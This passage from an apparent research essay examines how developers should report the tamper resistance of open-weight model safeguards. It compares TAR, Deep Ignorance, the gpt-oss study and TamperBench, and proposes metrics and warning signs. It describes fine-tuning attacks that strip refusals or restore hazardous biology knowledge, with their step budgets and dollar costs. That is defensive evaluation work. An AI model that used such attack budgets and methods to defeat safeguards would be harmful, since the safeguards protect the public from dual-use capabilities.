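> On [date], [tester] attacked [model, size and safeguard] by [permitted updates] on [amount and source of text]. The [number] attempts used [total tokens and FLOPs], or [dollars] at that month's prices. No attempt brought the model to [score] on [test] while keeping [share] of its original score on [test of general ability].

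For the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model and the staged search described earlier, it would read:

> In November 2026, an outside laboratory attacked a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained without text on dual-use biology. The laboratory used full fine-tuning and LoRA with at least 76 million trained parameters, on 153 million tokens from 24,453 documents that specialists had collected. It made 46 attempts, which used 1.2 billion tokens and 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in total, or $104 to $730 at that autumn's rental prices. No attempt brought the model to 43.2% on the 868 harder-to-guess WMDP biology questions while keeping 90% of its original score on MMLU questions outside biology.

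This claim is only an example, because no laboratory has run that search. The published experiment supports a narrower claim. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own safeguard in 2025 and reported the average of four runs. Those runs used about as many tokens as the 46-run search would, 1.2 billion, but gave the attacker far fewer chances to find settings that work.

The specimen uses MMLU rather than its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, because a model this weak may score close to chance on MMLU-Pro. The model would then have almost no measurable ability to lose, so a 10% limit on lost ability would be nearly meaningless.

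The threshold also needs a margin for error, because the unfiltered model's score has a standard error of 1.7 points. An equally capable attacked model could easily score 42% by chance, and the developer would wrongly report that the attack failed. A threshold of about 40%, two standard errors lower, would be safer.

For refusal safeguards, the claim should also name the grader. With the second of the two graders in *TamperBench*, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 for harmfulness after malicious attacks, against 0.76 for the undefended model. With the main grader, however, TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by only 0.12. Harmfulness tests also agree only moderately. Across the tampered models, the correlation between StrongREJECT and three other tests ranged from 0.54 to 0.71.

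### Four studies compared with the template

| Study | What it specifies | What it leaves open | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues | Model, text, optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes; 26 biology attacks of 500 steps, with three seeds each | The score at which the safeguard counts as broken; a utility limit for the attacked model | An 8-billion-parameter model regained little hazardous biology within 500 steps, on average |
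| *Deep Ignorance* | Model, text, 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens, hardware | The best single run; whether the reported 17 hours covers one run or four | Filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as circuit breaking, on average |
| gpt-oss study, by Wallace and colleagues | The attacker's aims and skill, a seven-figure computing budget, rival models for comparison | Steps, tokens and actual cost; relearning from the filtered documents | A simulated expert team gained little beyond what other open models offered in 2025 |
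| *TamperBench* | Nine attacks, 40 trials for each fine-tuning attack on each model, a 10% utility limit, the worst case | Safeguards based on missing knowledge; most models above 8 billion parameters; the smallest budget that succeeds | Refusal safeguards in all 21 models fail against an attacker who can search |

Only the first two rows report a safeguard that held, and in both cases the developers ran the tests. In the gpt-oss study, the attack removed nearly all refusals, so the study is not evidence of durability. OpenAI's case for release rested on the model's limited abilities. *TamperBench* reports failures, which need less documentation than successes because one working attack refutes a durability claim at that budget, while a claim that a safeguard held depends on how hard the testers tried.

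Readers can sometimes fill a gap themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues gave the attacker's limit in steps, but they also published the batch size and packed one of their biology datasets into samples of up to 256 tokens. At that length, a standard attack uses

$$500 \times 64 \times 256 \approx 8.2 \text{ million tokens},$$

which costs about 80 cents on an 8-billion-parameter model at the speed and price used for the running example. All 78 biology runs would cost about $65. Expressed in money, the claim is that the defence usually holds against an attacker who spends 80 cents on one run.

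The refusal version of TAR faced even shorter attacks. Each ran for ten epochs on 541 harmful examples in batches of 16 or 32, or about 170 to 340 steps. The abstract's "hundreds of steps" is also accurate for these attacks, but the model complied with most harmful requests afterward.

TAR sets no utility limit, and Tamirisa and colleagues report that in cases where it kept hazardous knowledge low, the attacked model also lost general ability. They argue that preserving this ability is the attacker's problem, which is reasonable because an attacker left with a useless model has failed. But the same damage could affect an honest developer whose training data happened to include some of the restricted biology, so a durability claim should report any loss of general ability.

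A durability claim should also state how much the defense lowers the model's performance before any attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the weight on tamper resistance in TAR's training from 1 to 4, average accuracy on the hazardous questions after attacks fell from 39.9% to 35.2%. The model's score on unrelated subjects before any attack also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%, compared with 67.3% for the undefended model. Their main results use the higher weight. Another developer might reasonably prefer the lower one, but would then have to claim less tamper resistance.

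### How TAR's claim went from thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first public version of their paper that adversaries could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the abstract of a later version.

The reason was the seed fault described earlier, which Tamirisa and colleagues traced to a software component that distributes data between GPUs. Because of this fault, the original tests could not show whether TAR would withstand a new data order.

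After correcting the fault, the team ran one 1,000-step attack five times, each time in a different order. The new abstract reports only the part of the result that held in all five runs, roughly the first 500 steps.

The later version still needs careful reading because one of its graphs, taken alone, would seem to support the original claim. It shows a 1,000-step attack making almost no progress, but the graph of five runs shows that this is only one of several possible outcomes.

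Tamirisa and colleagues also describe the results as near chance for nearly all attacks. Since the biology average is about ten points above chance, a few attacks must have done much better than the rest. So "withstood hundreds of steps" is a fair summary for most of the attacks, but not for the most successful ones.

### Why outside testers report smaller numbers

TAR's revision fits a pattern that Casper and colleagues found in research on safeguards added after pretraining. Developers often claim that their safeguards resist training on thousands of examples or more, but outside testers find that they resist several hundred steps at best.

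Part of this gap comes from comparing examples with steps. *TamperBench* repeats the finding but gives the developers' figures in steps as well, which makes the gap look larger than Casper and colleagues reported. The difference in units doesn't explain the whole gap, because the first TAR paper did claim resistance to thousands of steps, and the outside attacks that broke the defence took 1,000.

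Developers and outside testers also stop testing for different reasons. A developer can stop once the defence has withstood a respectable set of attacks, and reports the largest budget in that set. An outside tester keeps looking for an attack that works, then reports the budget that attack needed. Both figures can accurately describe what each team did.

Developers also fix a defence when an attack breaks it during development, as the TAR team did, whereas outsiders try different software, seeds and settings, as attackers would. The review may overstate the pattern somewhat, because a paper that breaks a well-known defence is probably easier to publish than one that confirms the defence works.

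The 10,000 steps reported in *Deep Ignorance* don't contradict the review's figure of several hundred, which concerns safeguards added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the knowledge out during pretraining. Elsewhere in the review, Casper and colleagues cite these filtered models as an example of resistance to thousands of steps.

The 10,000-step result also doesn't meet the review's standard of testing by outsiders, because the team that built the filtered models ran the attack. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers. The 2026 re-test by Rosati and colleagues cast doubt on the advantage of filtering, but it was much shorter. Until an independent team repeats the longer attack with a proper search, the 10,000-step figure is well documented but comes only from the developers.

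### Passing a test, breaking and the curve between

The simplest durability claim is that a safeguard withstood a fixed attack budget, such as 500 steps. This claim takes little compute to test and is easy to compare across models, but it doesn't show how close the safeguard came to failing or how many more steps it would have lasted.

The budget at which the safeguard breaks is more informative. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced the RepNoise defence, sets the goal of maximising the minimum number of training steps that a successful attack needs. If $A$ is the set of permitted attacks and $t^*(a)$ is the step at which attack $a$ first succeeds, that minimum is

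$$t_{\min} = \min_{a \in A} t^*(a).$$

Further testing can only lower the estimate of a safeguard's durability. Suppose one attack breaks a safeguard after 900 steps, another breaks it after 1,400, and a third still hasn't broken it after 5,000. The safeguard's durability is at most 900 steps, and a fourth attack might succeed in 200. A published breaking point is therefore an upper limit on durability, while a pass means only that the attacks tried did not succeed within the budget.

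Rosati and colleagues (2024) say a safeguard has weak resistance if the minimum number of training steps needed to undo it exceeds the attacker's budget. Strong resistance means that the safeguard holds for any number of steps. An experiment can't establish this because every experiment stops at some point. Establishing it would take a mathematical or cryptographic argument, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* encourages researchers to look for guarantees such as a proven bound on the number of examples needed to undo a defence.

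Some recent work claims only weak resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a defence called BECON against fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, varying the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. This conclusion is appropriately modest, but readers still need to know how much BECON slows the attack.

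Whether an attack has broken a defence also depends on the harmfulness threshold. Rosati and colleagues propose a strict threshold, the harmfulness of the ordinary safety-trained model before any attack. Under a lenient alternative, the defended model only has to end up less harmful than the ordinary one after an attack. They regard the lenient version as a research goal, not an actual defence.

The two thresholds are so far apart that TAR's refusal results meet the lenient one after tampering but fail the strict one even before it. Harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model 31.4% of the time before tampering and 63.9% afterwards, compared with 14.7% and 72.5% for the ordinary model.

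A third approach is to report the whole course of the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model which stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is much more resistant than one which fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They combine safety and general ability in a single score, the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

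Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Both are measured every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the run rather than sums.

Three invented models illustrate what the score measures. Safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3 in models A and B when the safeguard breaks, but stays at 0.7 in model C.

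| Model | Capability throughout | Step at which the safeguard breaks | Product at step 500 | Average product over the run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.6 | 400 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.6 | 50 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.3 | Never | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The average distinguishes A from B, which a test at the end of the attack could not do. But B and C have almost the same average, even though B's safeguard failed almost immediately and C's never broke.

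The real results have the same problem. TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text, because its average capability was only 0.144. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with no added tamper defence, came first with 0.358. The ranking helps someone choose a model for ordinary work, but it doesn't show which safeguard takes longest to break.

TAR's average safety of 0.917 is suspiciously high. It means the model answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, while a model that lacked the knowledge would get about 25% by guessing among the four options. The more likely explanation is that the model often gave no usable answer, a problem *TamperBench* also found with the released TAR model on a different multiple-choice test.

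Small differences in TRI mean little because each test had only 100 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of five percentage points. The best of the three defended Llama models scored 0.321, against 0.316 for the undefended one, which was also a slightly newer version of Llama.

A deeper difference between the TRI and a utility constraint is how they treat damage to the model during the attack. The TRI falls when an attack reduces the model's general ability, so a safeguard that made the model useless to anyone who trained it on harmful text would score badly. Under a utility constraint, the same safeguard would succeed, because the attacker would be left without a useful model. Dahlgren and Muhamed let users weight safety and capability differently, but any positive weight on capability still penalises that damage.

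Publishing the safety and capability curves separately avoids this problem and lets readers find the breaking point for their own threshold. The measurements have to be frequent because, as Dahlgren and Muhamed found, models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack. An attacker can save the weights at any step and keep the best version, so the attack would succeed even if the safeguard failed only briefly between two measurements.

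### Routes that a fine-tuning claim leaves out

A claim about fine-tuning covers the resources needed for only one way of making a model harmful, but an attacker can choose whichever way needs the least. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* report that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remain vulnerable to attacks that need fewer resources and involve no training.

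A developer who has tested only fine-tuning should therefore claim that the model "withstood fine-tuning" within the stated budget. The broader claim "tamper-resistant" also requires tests of the methods that need fewer resources than fine-tuning.

### Signs of a claim that cannot be relied on

A reader can find many problems without running an experiment:

- The claim gives a number of steps or examples but no batch size, so nobody can calculate how much text the attacker used.
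- The developers did not run the same attacks on the undefended model. An attack that fails against an ordinary model is too weak to test a defence.
- The learning rates cover a narrow range. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends starting at a rate too low for the model to learn anything and continuing to one high enough to ruin it. If no run damaged the model, the search may have stopped too soon.
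- The headline figure is an average, and the worst result is missing or hard to find.
- The test attacks use the same text, settings or data orders as the attacks simulated during the defence's training.
- The attacked model scores far below guessing on a multiple-choice test. It may know the answers but fail to give them in the required format.
- The defended model was much less capable than the original before the attack, and the claim gives only the change since then.
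- The text and the tables disagree. The TAR paper, for example, gives the refusal model's average after tampering as 61.7% in one place and 63.9% in another. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, but a larger one could.
- The developers report no successful attack of any kind. Since enough training defeats any safeguard, they probably stopped before finding the limit. Rosati and colleagues ask developers to explain when their defence fails and to design attacks for someone who knows how it works.
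- Nobody outside the team has attacked the defended model, and the team has not released the weights that would let them try.
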